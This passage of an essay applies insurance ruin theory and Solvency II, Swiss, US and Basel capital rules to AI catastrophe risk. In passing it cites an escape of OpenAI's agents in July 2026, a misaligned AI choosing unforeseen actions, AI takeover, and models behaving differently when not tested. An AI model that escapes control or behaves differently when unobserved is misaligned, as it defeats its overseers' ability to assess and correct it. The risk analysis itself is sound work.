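Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, prove the general result for models in which a hidden parameter is fixed at the start and claims then follow the Cramér-Lundberg model with that value. As capital grows, the ruin probability falls towards the probability that expected claims are at least as large as premiums, but never below it.

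An unknown parameter also gives claims a heavier tail. If claims are exponential but their mean is unknown, a huge claim is less surprising because the mean might be high. Albrecher and colleagues show that if the reciprocal of the mean follows a gamma distribution, each individual claim has a Pareto tail. One such gamma distribution produces exactly the tail (1 + x)^(−2), for which an insurer with independent claims needs about 800 units of capital to meet a 0.5 percent tolerance. If the claims instead share one unknown mean, their formula implies that the ruin probability at the same premium is at least 19 percent, however much capital the insurer holds. A single claim has the same distribution in both cases, so an actuary cannot tell from one claim which case applies.

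The insurer does have time to correct its premium, because the floor applies to ruin at any time in the future. If the true claim rate is 1.3, the surplus falls by only 0.05 a month, so 25 units last about 40 years on average. About 11 years of claims would typically be enough to make the actuaries 95 percent sure of the higher rate, and they could then raise the premium. (In 1972, Hans Bühlmann studied premiums that adjust to experience in this way.) Capital keeps the insurer solvent in the meantime, but it can learn the rate only because those 11 years bring around 170 claims, none of which ruins it.

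### What a clean record proves

A total loss can happen only once, so the only record anyone can have of it is a clean one. If the chance of catastrophe is p a year, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. To establish with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance is no higher than p, n has to be large enough to bring this below 5 percent. For one in 200, the yearly tolerance in Solvency II, that takes

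n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598 years

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below p takes about 3/p years without a catastrophe, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million years. The four years since the release of ChatGPT rule out only yearly chances above 53 percent.

Pooling data across companies can shorten the wait. Sixty similar insurers observed for ten years provide 600 company-years of evidence, as long as they fail independently. AI developers could hardly claim independence when three providers supply the models behind most deployments. Their systems also change quickly, and a clean record with weaker models provides little evidence about a stronger one.

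A decision-maker who starts with estimated probabilities learns just as slowly. Suppose someone sees a 5 percent chance that AI carries a 2 percent annual risk of catastrophe, and a 95 percent chance that the annual risk is only 0.01 percent. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability of the higher risk falls only to 4.1 percent, because even at that risk there was an 82 percent chance of getting through those years without one.

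Even a very long record of survival may be weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe how this problem affected the argument that the Brookhaven particle collider was safe because cosmic rays had long caused similar collisions. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who looks at Earth's record must live on a planet that has survived, so observers would see the same record even if such collisions often destroyed planets. They corrected for this bias using a model of when planets form, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years on a safety report that hadn't accounted for the bias.

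Smaller incidents are a better source of evidence because people survive to study them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system, because insurers lack the frequency and severity data they need to set prices. Such a database could make ordinary AI losses insurable within a few years. It would provide evidence about total losses only if they have the same causes as the recorded incidents, as they would if a loss of control began like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

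### When the safety argument may be wrong

Without a record, a developer has to argue from theory that a catastrophe is unlikely. Ord and colleagues show that the chance of a flaw in the argument can matter far more than its conclusion. The probability of catastrophe has two parts:

P = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the report contains a serious error, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it did. The possibility of error then contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the reader's estimate of the risk. The possibility that the report is right contributes only about one in a billion, so the total is about 10,000 times the report's figure. If a refined calculation lowered that figure to one in a trillion, the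 total would hardly change.

A 1 percent chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, and about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Physicists designing the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. One safety argument for the Brookhaven collider used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

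A second team's assessment of the same collider shows why nobody should rely on the exact value of such a bound. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the team put the risk below one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this a comfortable margin. After Adrian Kent pointed out problems in the analysis, the team revised its bound to one in 50,000, a tenfold change.

An error could also have made the risk look too high, which matters for middling estimates, but an estimate below one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true figure to be lower. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that safe, because without any plausible mechanism, dropping it is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. In their main example, it raises the estimated risk from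 one in a billion to one in a million, and if there were a 90 percent chance that their method was wrong, the estimate would still be about one in ten million.

The hardest number to justify is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give it for a collider. For AI it is probably much higher than one in a thousand, because someone who stops believing a safety argument returns to their general view of AI risk. If they put that risk at 5 percent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a 1 percent chance of a flaw means a total risk of at least one in 2,000, whatever figure the developer gives in its safety case.

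Adding a second, independent argument helps far more than refining a calculation. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider offered three arguments that a black hole would not swallow the Earth, each needed only if the previous ones failed. In the AI example, two independent arguments that each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed would lower the minimum from one in 2,000 to one in 200,000. But if both also assumed, for example, that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that assumption had a 0.1 percent chance of being false, the minimum would be about one in 20,000. Five evaluations that share this assumption therefore provide much less assurance than five independent arguments would.

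### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued for a stronger result, that an unknown loss distribution can make the expected loss from a catastrophe infinite. This "dismal theorem," from Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, combines a statistical fact with an assumption about what people value.

Estimating a distribution's spread from limited data gives the forecast a fatter tail. If a quantity follows a normal distribution with known mean and spread, its chance of exceeding the mean by more than five standard deviations is about 1 in 3.5 million. If a forecaster has to estimate both from ten observations, the chance that the next one exceeds the estimated mean by more than five estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 2,000. With 100 observations it is about 1 in 700,000, still five times as high as when both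 are known. More data thin the tail, but with any finite amount it still falls off more slowly than the tail of the normal distribution.

The argument assumes that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer. With a coefficient of risk aversion γ of 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. For the average value to stay finite, each further tenfold fall must be less than a hundredth as likely as the last. Probabilities in Weitzman's fattened tail fall too slowly to meet this condition, so the average is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything today to secure one more unit of consumption in the worst futures.

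Weitzman knew that nobody could act on an infinite value, so he put a floor under consumption, linked to the value people place on survival. The result then depends on where the floor is. A 1 in 10,000 chance that consumption falls to a thousandth of today's level would alone make a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption worth 100 times what a unit is worth now. Lowering the floor tenfold would add another 5,000 times today's value, even if a fall that far were half as likely.

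William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any price to remove even the tiniest chance of losing everything, and they don't behave that way. Robert Pindyck added that if this value has an upper limit, a fat tail doesn't by itself justify drastic action, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more action than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman answered Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form.

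Nordhaus seems right to reject Weitzman's infinite expected loss. On Charles Jones's scale, extinction is a loss of 6 units of utility, so the expected loss from extinction is finite for any distribution. But Weitzman's statistical point still holds, and it is what matters for a ruin probability. The chance of an extreme loss depends mostly on parameters that are hard to estimate from ordinary data, so an estimate that accounts for this uncertainty should be higher than the one a fitted model gives.

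### The worst case among many models

A regulator who can't settle on one distribution can consider many and plan for the worst of them. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, do this for ruin by considering every model within a set distance of a baseline model. If we picture probability as sand spread over all the ways the insurer's surplus could develop, the distance between two models is the work needed to move the sand from one arrangement to the other. In their ruin example, this work rises with the square of how far each grain travels.

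The worst model within the allowed budget changes the paths on which the surplus almost ran out so that they end in ruin, starting with those that came closest. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the resulting ruin probability equals the baseline probability for an insurer with less capital. In their example, an insurer with 200 units of capital has to plan as if it had 69.

The baseline in that example uses only the mean and variance of the claims, so it has a thin tail. The actual claims have a Pareto tail with exponent 2.2. The ruin probabilities below cover 100 periods at a safety loading of 10 percent. The figures for the baseline and for heavy-tailed claims are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

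| Capital | Thin-tailed baseline | Approximation for heavy-tailed claims | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1 in 20 billion | 0.09% | 1.0% |

At 200 units, the baseline is wrong by a factor of nearly 20 million, while the worst case is only about 11 times too high. Keeping the probability of ruin below 1 percent takes about 200 units in the worst case, compared with 60 to 70 under the baseline. When insurers distrust a model, they already multiply premiums or capital by three or four, a multiple known as the "hysteria factor". This method gives them a basis for choosing the multiple.

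The answer depends on the budget, however. At high levels of capital, the worst-case probability in this example is roughly 400/u², and the 400 grows in proportion to the budget. Quadrupling the budget would double the capital needed for a 1 percent tolerance, to about 400 units. Making it about 100 times as large would make worst-case ruin certain for an insurer with 200 units. Blanchet and Murthy estimate the budget from a sample of claims. A regulator of AI would have no such sample, so it would have to choose the budget by judgment and could get almost any answer.

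The worst case also depends on how distance from the baseline is measured. Relative entropy, the most common measure, excludes any model that allows an event the baseline treats as impossible. If a developer's baseline leaves out total loss, so does every model in the set, and even the worst case looks survivable. A cruder approach is to assume a 1 percent chance that the baseline is wrong, and certain ruin if it is. The worst-case ruin probability is then at least 1 percent, the same kind of floor that an uncertain claim rate produces.

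### Imagining the losses first

All these methods can only cover losses that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that many possible AI disasters have never happened and some have never been imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of catastrophe, that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and that the two groups repeat this regularly.

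Carpenter and colleagues begin by modeling losses as a compound Poisson process, as ruin theory does. If catastrophes of type k arrive at an average rate of λₖ per year and cause an average loss of ξₖ, the expected annual loss from that type is λₖ × ξₖ. They then sort events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". A new story moves an event from the third class to the second, and a real disaster moves one into the first.

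In each round, a public or private agency writes a story in which one event leads to the next, with enough detail about places, people and systems for underwriters to price the damage. The story should include at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster, so that the exercise also reveals countermeasures. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent for an attack on the New York subway, and security agencies could have stopped the plot by monitoring the terrorist's requests to the system. The underwriters estimate the story's probability and losses, and also update their estimates for real events. The agency combines the estimates, publishes the results and starts on the next story. Carpenter and colleagues advise continuing as long as another round is worth more than it costs.

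They call the total the process-knowable risk estimate. The invented figures below show how it differs from an estimate based on history alone.

| Type of event | Rate | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: serious failures of deployed systems | 2 a year | $50 million | $100 million |
| Imagined: week-long cloud outage | 1 in 50 years | $10 billion | $200 million |
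| Imagined: attack on a national power grid | 1 in 200 years | $100 billion | $500 million |
| Not yet imagined | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The combined estimate is $800 million a year, and history alone gives $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for an analyst who relies on history but still picks up a fraction π of the imagined risks from general conversation. That analyst's estimate is too low, compared with theirs, by

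(1 − π) × λₖ × ξₖ

summed over all the imagined events. If π is 20 percent, the analyst arrives at $240 million and misses $560 million. The gap in volatility is even wider. If every loss equals its average, adding the imagined events raises the standard deviation of yearly losses from about $70 million to $7.2 billion. The table can also feed a ruin calculation, which Carpenter and colleagues don't carry out. For a company with $20 billion in capital that would have to pay for all these losses, the grid attack alone adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to the ruin probability.

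But the formula measures distance from their own estimate, so it doesn't show which analyst is closer to the truth. If the real rate of grid attacks were one in 10,000 years, the true total would be about $310 million, and the history-based $240 million would be much closer than $800 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but assume the errors average out to zero. That is reasonable for car insurance, where claims soon correct a biased estimate, but events that have never happened produce no claims to correct one.

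Keeping writers and underwriters apart is supposed to limit such bias. A writer who has spent weeks on a vivid disaster may come to find it likely, while an underwriter who had no part in writing it can still judge it nearly impossible. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar split for safety cases, in which one team assesses a risk and another tries to show that it is real. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are too anxious themselves, so that one exaggerated estimate could trigger an unjustified ban. In their model, results improve when underwriters correct more strongly for more extreme stories, but the model assumes this skill without explaining where it would come from.

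The more precisely a scenario specifies an attack, the easier the damage is to price, but the less likely that exact attack is. An underwriter therefore has to decide which group of similar attacks each scenario represents. If two of these groups overlap, adding their probabilities counts some attacks twice.

Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that their basic model leaves out disasters that set off other disasters, and that writers may keep inventing variations on what they already know. A misaligned AI system might deliberately choose actions that nobody has prepared for, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret. The model also assumes that average losses are finite, which is doubtful for some kinds of cyberattack. The last row of the table stays blank no matter how many scenarios people write, and a long list of priced scenarios could make people forget about that row.

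### The terrorism precedent

The model for this exercise is an annual US Treasury survey of insurers. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, to share extreme terrorism losses between insurers and the government. The Treasury has run the survey, which it calls a data call, every year since 2016, and all but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In one part, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost them.

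In an earlier scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. In the 2026 version, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers work out their losses on property, business interruption and injured workers, and how much of the total the government would have to pay. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion.

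Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government set up a similar exercise for AI. They wrote in August 2026, a few months after the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the threats from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. They note that RAND and others already run war games about loss of control, but that these don't produce systematic estimates of the damage. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year and gets responses from at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers. Lloyd's of London also runs disaster scenarios, in which 57 firms took part in 2023. By one estimate, more than 700 took part in the American data call in 2017.

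One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, so the exercise might have to grow until it no longer resembled the original. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that many AI disasters would cause familiar kinds of damage. An insurer that can price a week-long cloud outage can do so whether a person or an AI system caused it. They also point out that people considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001, and that a working market for terrorism insurance now exists.

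That is a good case for asking insurers about losses. The essay also claims that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. But that requires probabilities, and the terrorism data call asks mainly for losses. *Dark Speculation* would ask underwriters for both, but the data call has given insurers practice at pricing attacks without estimating their frequency, so their experience supports only half of the method. It is also little help with permanent loss of control, for which no policy would pay out and no underwriter has relevant experience.

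### Informative numbers and precise ones

An estimate is informative if it would have been different had the risk been different. Loss estimates for specific scenarios can pass this test, because they depend on things insurers can count, such as buildings, policies and hours without power. Estimated probabilities of unprecedented events often fail it. An underwriter who puts the probability of an AI takeover at 0.4 percent might well give the same figure if the risk were ten times higher.

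A wide spread between independent estimates is one sign that the loss distribution is unknown. Suppose five underwriters put the yearly chance of the same disaster at 1 in 50, 1 in 500, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500,000. The average is 0.44 percent, which would just meet a tolerance of 0.5 percent. Without the first estimate, the average would be 0.06 percent. The median is 0.02 percent. An agency that published only the average would hide that its experts disagreed by a factor of 10,000. The terrorism data call reports its results in aggregated, anonymous form, so an AI version would need to publish the spread as well.

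A second check, which Ord and colleagues recommend, is to forecast smaller events and compare the forecasts with what happens. If the underwriters' model predicts ten AI incidents a year that cost over $10 million and 25 occur in one year, they should revise it, because the chance of that many or more under the model is about 1 in 20,000. Passing this check is less conclusive than failing it, because a model can predict common losses well and still be badly wrong about rare ones.

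Even a poor estimate can settle a decision if every plausible value leads to the same answer. Suppose a regulator tolerates at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of total loss a year, the highest risk that Britain's safety regulator accepts for a member of the public. If credible estimates range from 1 in 95 to 1 in 1,000, all of them exceed the limit. If they range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the decision depends on the true value, and none of these methods can yet narrow it down for loss of control. If a developer reported a precise figure of 1 in 20,000 in that situation, the regulator still wouldn't know whether the limit had been met.

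## How insurance and bank regulators turn a tolerance into a capital requirement

Insurance regulators can't be sure how large rare losses will be, but they still have to tell each company how much capital to hold. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, a company must hold enough that the chance of a year's losses exceeding its capital is at most 1 in 200. This works fairly well for losses that money can cover, but a company with a 1-in-250 yearly chance of losing everything can pass the test.

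### Earlier rules based on ruin theory

Ruin theory entered insurance law long before Solvency II. In Finland, the actuary Teivo Pentikäinen used it in the early 1950s to help design an equalisation reserve, a fund that insurers fill in years with few claims and draw on in bad years.

Campagne, a Dutch insurance mathematician, led a study for the organisation that became the OECD. He assumed that an insurer's expenses take 42 percent of its premiums. From past results, he estimated that claims would exceed 83 percent of premiums only about three times in 10,000 years. At that level, claims and expenses would total 125 percent of premiums, so an insurer needed capital equal to 25 percent of a year's premiums to survive such a year. The first European directive on non-life insurance, in 1973, set lower ratios of 16 to 18 percent of premiums, with an alternative calculation based on claims.

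Fixed ratios were easy to check, but they ignored investment risk. An insurer that put its money into shares needed no more capital than one that bought government bonds.

### Why one in 200

The European Commission's *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007) explains how officials chose the new figure, a yearly ruin probability of 0.5 percent, which began as a working hypothesis in 2005. Officials believed it roughly matched a BBB credit rating, which Standard & Poor's gave to insurers with "good" capital. Supervisors then tested it on insurers in 24 countries. The capital requirement for non-life insurers would rise to 2.5 to 4.5 times its previous level, but most already held enough capital to meet it.

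A stricter standard would have protected policyholders better but also raised costs and made European insurers less competitive abroad. The European Commission concluded that a tolerance of 0.5 percent best balanced these aims. In its summary, the Commission scored the chosen standard, a stricter one and a looser one from 0 to ++ on aims such as competitiveness, but didn't estimate the cost of an insurer's failure. The tolerance therefore came largely from credit ratings and from what the industry could afford.

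Tolerating a small chance of ruin is defensible for insurers because they are replaceable. If 1,000 insurers each had a 0.5 percent annual chance of ruin, five would fail in an average year, and other companies could usually take over their policies.

### From the tolerance to an amount of money

Recital 64, in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), the law behind Solvency II, says insurers must hold enough capital that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases". Article 101 turns this tolerance into a calculation by setting the capital requirement equal to the value-at-risk of the insurer's own funds at 99.5 percent over one year. This is the loss in own funds that the insurer has only a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding in that year. Own funds are roughly what the insurer owns minus what it expects to owe.

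Insurers can calculate the requirement with a standard formula, which estimates separately for each kind of risk how much the insurer would lose in a one-in-200 year. The main risks are insurance claims (life, health and non-life), falling markets, and the default of companies that owe the insurer money. The 384-page *Solvency II Calibration Paper* (2010) explains the formula's settings. It was published by CEIOPS, the committee of European insurance supervisors at the time.

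Boonen (2015), in *Solvency II Solvency Capital Requirement for life insurance companies*, describes how the formula works for an insurer that pays pensions. One test is a 39 percent fall in the value of shares listed in Europe or other OECD countries. An insurer with €256 million in such shares would lose about €100 million, which is its charge for this risk. Another test is a permanent 20 percent drop in death rates. If longer lives would add €60 million to the pensions the insurer owes, its charge for this second risk is €60 million.

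Both disasters are unlikely to happen in the same year, so the formula doesn't simply add the charges. It assumes a correlation of 0.25 between market risk and life-insurance risk and combines them as follows:

√(100² + 60² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 60) ≈ 129

The insurer therefore needs €129 million for the two risks together, €31 million less than their sum. If the formula treated the risks as independent, the total would be €117 million.

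A working party of American actuaries examined these correlations in *Solvency II Standard Formula and NAIC Risk-Based Capital (RBC)* (2012). The correlations are meant to describe how risks behave together in extreme years, when data are scarcest, and all of them are multiples of 0.25. The final requirement therefore depends on rounded judgments and is less precise than it looks.

An insurer can replace all or part of the standard formula with its own internal model if its supervisor approves. Under the articles that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the insurer must show that it also uses the model to run the business, compare the model's forecasts with actual results, and document when the model doesn't work. Supervisors can make the insurer run the model on a benchmark portfolio, or calculate its capital requirement with the standard formula for comparison. As a last resort,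 they can require the insurer to hold extra capital, for instance if the model has serious flaws.

### When capital falls short

A second, lower threshold, the minimum capital requirement, uses a simpler formula that corresponds to a 15 percent yearly chance of ruin. It must be between 25 and 45 percent of the main requirement, or between €32 million and €58 million for the insurer that needs €129 million. The European Parliament and Council set out what happens when capital falls below each threshold.

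| | Below the main requirement | Below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the supervisor | Immediately | Immediately |
| Submit a plan | Within two months | Within one month |
| Restore capital or cut risk | Within six months, or nine with an extension | Within three months |
| If that fails | Tighter controls, such as a freeze on assets | Loss of the licence |

This sequence gives supervisors time to act while the insurer can still pay its claims. Suppose the insurer has €150 million of capital, the main requirement is €129 million and the minimum is €50 million. A loss of €30 million would trigger a recovery plan with €120 million left. But a single loss of €160 million would wipe out its capital and breach both requirements at once. When claims are heavy-tailed, ruin often comes from a single loss like this, and the deadlines do little to prevent it.

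### What the latest amendments change

The EU has since revised the rules, and the detailed revisions should apply from 30 January 2027, according to the law firm Ashurst. They keep the 99.5 percent standard but change how insurers calculate the capital it requires. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) reports that the changes are meant to remove "unjustified layers of prudence" and free capital for investment.

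The new rules lower the risk margin, which insurers set aside on top of expected claims. The margin reflects what another company would charge for holding the capital needed to take over the policies. The rules cut the assumed yearly cost of that capital from 6 to 4.75 percent, which reduces the margin by about 21 percent, according to the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025). If the policies needed €100 million of capital for ten years, the margin would fall from €60 million to €47.5 million before discounting, and the difference would count as own funds.

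The amendments also revise the treatment of shares that insurers commit to holding for the long term. With the supervisor's approval, these shares carry a 22 percent charge instead of 39 percent. If all the shares in the earlier example qualified, the charge for them would fall from €100 million to €56 million, and the combined requirement from €129 million to €92 million. The argument for the lower charge is that an insurer that doesn't have to sell can wait for prices to recover. But the shares could still lose just as much within a year, the period the 99.5 percent standard covers.

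Another amendment corrects a flaw that made the requirement too low. The old test for falling interest rates cut current rates proportionally, so a 50 percent cut would lower a 4 percent rate by two percentage points but a 0.2 percent rate by only a tenth of a point. The test was therefore weakest when rates were already low, even though low rates hurt many life insurers. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, concluded that the test didn't meet the 99.5 percent standard, according to Milliman's *Solvency II 2020 Review SCR Standard Formula*. The new rules explicitly allow for negative rates, according to PwC's *Regulatory watch Solvency II*. By the time the new rules apply, insurers will have used the old test for about eleven years.

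Overall, the European Commission expects the review to increase the capital that insurers hold above their requirements. A regulator can thus relax or tighten the rule considerably by changing the rule's assumptions, without changing its official tolerance.

### Swiss, American and bank rules

Other regulators measure the danger differently.

| Rules | Measure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency II | Value-at-risk, 99.5 percent | One year |
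| Swiss Solvency Test | Expected shortfall, worst 1 percent | One year |
| US risk-based capital for insurers | Formula with no overall target probability | Varies by risk |
| Basel rules for loans | Value-at-risk, 99.9 percent | One year |
| Newer Basel rules for trading | Expected shortfall, worst 2.5 percent | Ten days or more |

The Swiss test uses expected shortfall, the average loss in a specified worst fraction of cases. In the original version of the test, insurers also estimated their losses in a set of disaster scenarios and added these to their loss distribution with assigned probabilities. This lets a regulator include disasters missing from past data.

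The American rules rely more on intervention than on a stated tolerance. State regulators compare an insurer's capital with a benchmark called the authorized control level. An insurer below 200 percent of that level must submit a plan. Below 150 percent, the regulator examines the company and can order changes. Below 100 percent, the regulator may take control, and below 70 percent it must. The American working party found that the charges for claims and reserves were based on a probability of 87.5 percent, far lower than Solvency II's. This doesn't show that the whole requirement is looser, because the charges cover different periods and feed into a different formula.

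The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, set a stricter standard of 99.9 percent for loans, or one failure in 1,000 years. The European Commission noted that supporters usually justify the stricter standard by the damage that bank failures do to the financial system. For trading, the older Basel rules multiplied a ten-day value-at-risk at 99 percent by at least three. The Committee later replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, although some countries have delayed the change.

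### Losses beyond the cut-off

Value-at-risk is the loss at which the worst cases begin, and it doesn't measure how bad they get. Suppose an insurer has a 0.4 percent chance of losing 100 in a year and a 99.6 percent chance of losing nothing. Its value-at-risk at 99.5 percent is zero, so by that measure the insurer needs no capital for this risk. Its expected shortfall over the worst 1 percent of cases is 40, because it loses 100 in two fifths of those cases and nothing in the rest.

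| Possible loss over a year | Value-at-risk, 99.5 percent | Expected shortfall, worst 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 10 | 26 | 27 |
| Pareto-type tail, (1 + x)^(−2) | 13 | 19 |
| 0.4 percent chance of 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.4 percent chance of 10,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 0.6 percent chance of 100 | 100 | 60 |

The choice between value-at-risk and expected shortfall hardly matters for losses without extreme outliers. Boonen found that the EU could switch to expected shortfall without changing the capital requirement if it used a level of about 98.8 percent. The two measures differ most when a disaster is rare and very large. Value-at-risk can also change abruptly near the cut-off. If the chance of losing 100 rises from 0.4 to 0.6 percent, the capital requirement jumps from zero to 100.

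European officials knew about this weakness. The European Commission called expected shortfall "an excellent risk measure in theory" but expected it to cost more and to lead to modelling errors. The concern about errors is reasonable, because an average beyond the cut-off depends on the losses for which insurers have the least data. The Commission chose value-at-risk as the standard and let insurers use other measures in their own models if they gave policyholders equal protection.

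Under value-at-risk, a company can also lower its capital requirement by splitting itself up. Suppose a company has two independent businesses, each with a 0.4 percent chance of losing 100. The chance that at least one of them loses 100 is about 0.8 percent, which is above the 0.5 percent cut-off, so the combined company needs 100 in capital. If it splits in two, neither half needs any. Under expected shortfall, splitting raises the total requirement from about 100 to 160, because each half needs 80.

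A company with a 1-in-250 yearly chance of destroying everything would still have a value-at-risk of zero for that danger, because the chance is below the 0.5 percent that the rule allows. If one calculation combined all the company's risks, the danger would take up 0.4 percentage points of that limit, leaving 0.1 for ordinary ruin. If ordinary losses were normally distributed, the company could pass by holding 20 percent more capital. A formula that calculates each risk separately wouldn't require any extra capital.

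A rule based on expected shortfall at least makes an insurer hold capital against such a danger. If capital costs 6 percent a year, holding 40 costs the insurer 2.4 a year, so it has reason to pay up to that much to remove the risk. But 40 in capital doesn't cover a loss of 100, so the chance of ruin is still 0.4 percent.

A capital rule based on expected shortfall would require about $32 quadrillion in capital for a 0.4 percent yearly chance of killing 8 billion people. This values each life at $10 million, the American figure that Charles Jones used. The total is more than 200 times what the world produces in a year. No company could hold that much, so the rule would work as a ban.

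### Surcharges for banks whose failure does more harm

Solvency II applies the same 99.5 percent standard to every insurer, whatever its importance to the financial system. The Basel rules, by contrast, have since the 2008 financial crisis required the world's most important banks to hold extra capital because their failure would harm many people besides their own customers and owners.

The US Federal Reserve based its version of the surcharge on expected impact, which is the probability that a bank fails multiplied by the harm its failure would do. The surcharge is meant to bring a large bank's expected impact down to that of an ordinary one:

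probability for large bank × harm from large bank = probability for ordinary bank × harm from ordinary bank

If regulators tolerate a 0.5 percent yearly chance of failure for an ordinary bank, and a large bank's failure would do ten times as much harm, the large bank's chance must be no more than 0.05 percent. The capital this takes depends on the tail of the bank's losses. If losses are normally distributed, the large bank needs about 28 percent more capital than the ordinary bank. If large losses have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2, it needs more than three times as much.

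Regulators use indicators such as a bank's size, its ties to other banks, and how hard it would be to replace, because they can't directly measure the harm its failure would cause. The Basel surcharges range from 1 to 3.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The basic rules already require 7 percent in the highest-quality capital, so the surcharge raises that requirement by 14 to 50 percent.

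The surcharge is the most useful of these rules for a regulator of AI because it ties the tolerance to the harm done to outsiders. The earlier calculation that held expected deaths constant uses the same principle. But a bank can meet its stricter limit by holding more capital, which wouldn't help a developer address the risk of total loss.

### Losses that strike together

The requirement of 129 for charges of 100 and 60 assumes that the two disasters rarely happen together. If the insurer's two risks are normally distributed and always move together, it needs the full 160. With only 129, its yearly chance of ruin is about 1.9 percent, nearly four times the official tolerance.

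The square-root formula works for normally distributed risks with a stable correlation. Boonen cites research showing that it can severely underestimate the capital requirement when risks depend on each other in more complicated ways. For instance, two risks might be almost unrelated in most years but both cause large losses in a crisis.

The American insurance group AIG suffered losses of this kind in 2008 because a subsidiary had sold protection against losses on securities backed largely by home loans. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, AIG's model gave a 99.85 percent chance that owners of the safest securities would have no real losses. A 99.5 percent value-at-risk rule would require no capital against the remaining 0.15 percent chance, however large the loss. When house prices fell across the country, the securities lost value together, and AIG's customers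 demanded collateral that it couldn't provide. The US government committed up to $182 billion to keep AIG going.

Capital rules can make such a crisis worse. If many insurers fall below their requirements at once and sell shares to reduce their risk, prices drop further and more insurers fall below theirs. To limit this, Solvency II adjusts the fall in share prices that its test assumes, which can be up to ten percentage points bigger after a large rise in the market and up to ten points smaller after a large drop.

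If a market crash or a major catastrophe affects a large part of the industry, supervisors can also give insurers up to seven extra years to restore their capital. This may prevent a wave of forced sales, but it leaves policyholders with weaker insurers for longer. It also assumes that the crisis will pass and that the industry can rebuild.

### The year after a bad year

A one-year test can miss losses that become foreseeable during a bad year but fall in later years. Suppose an insurer expects claims of 100 this year and 100 next year, and its one-in-200 bad year brings claims of 150. Capital of 50 would cover the excess. But if the high claims also show that injuries cost more than expected, next year's expected claims might rise to 110. The insurer would then end the year with no capital left and 10 less than it needs to cover next year's expected claims.

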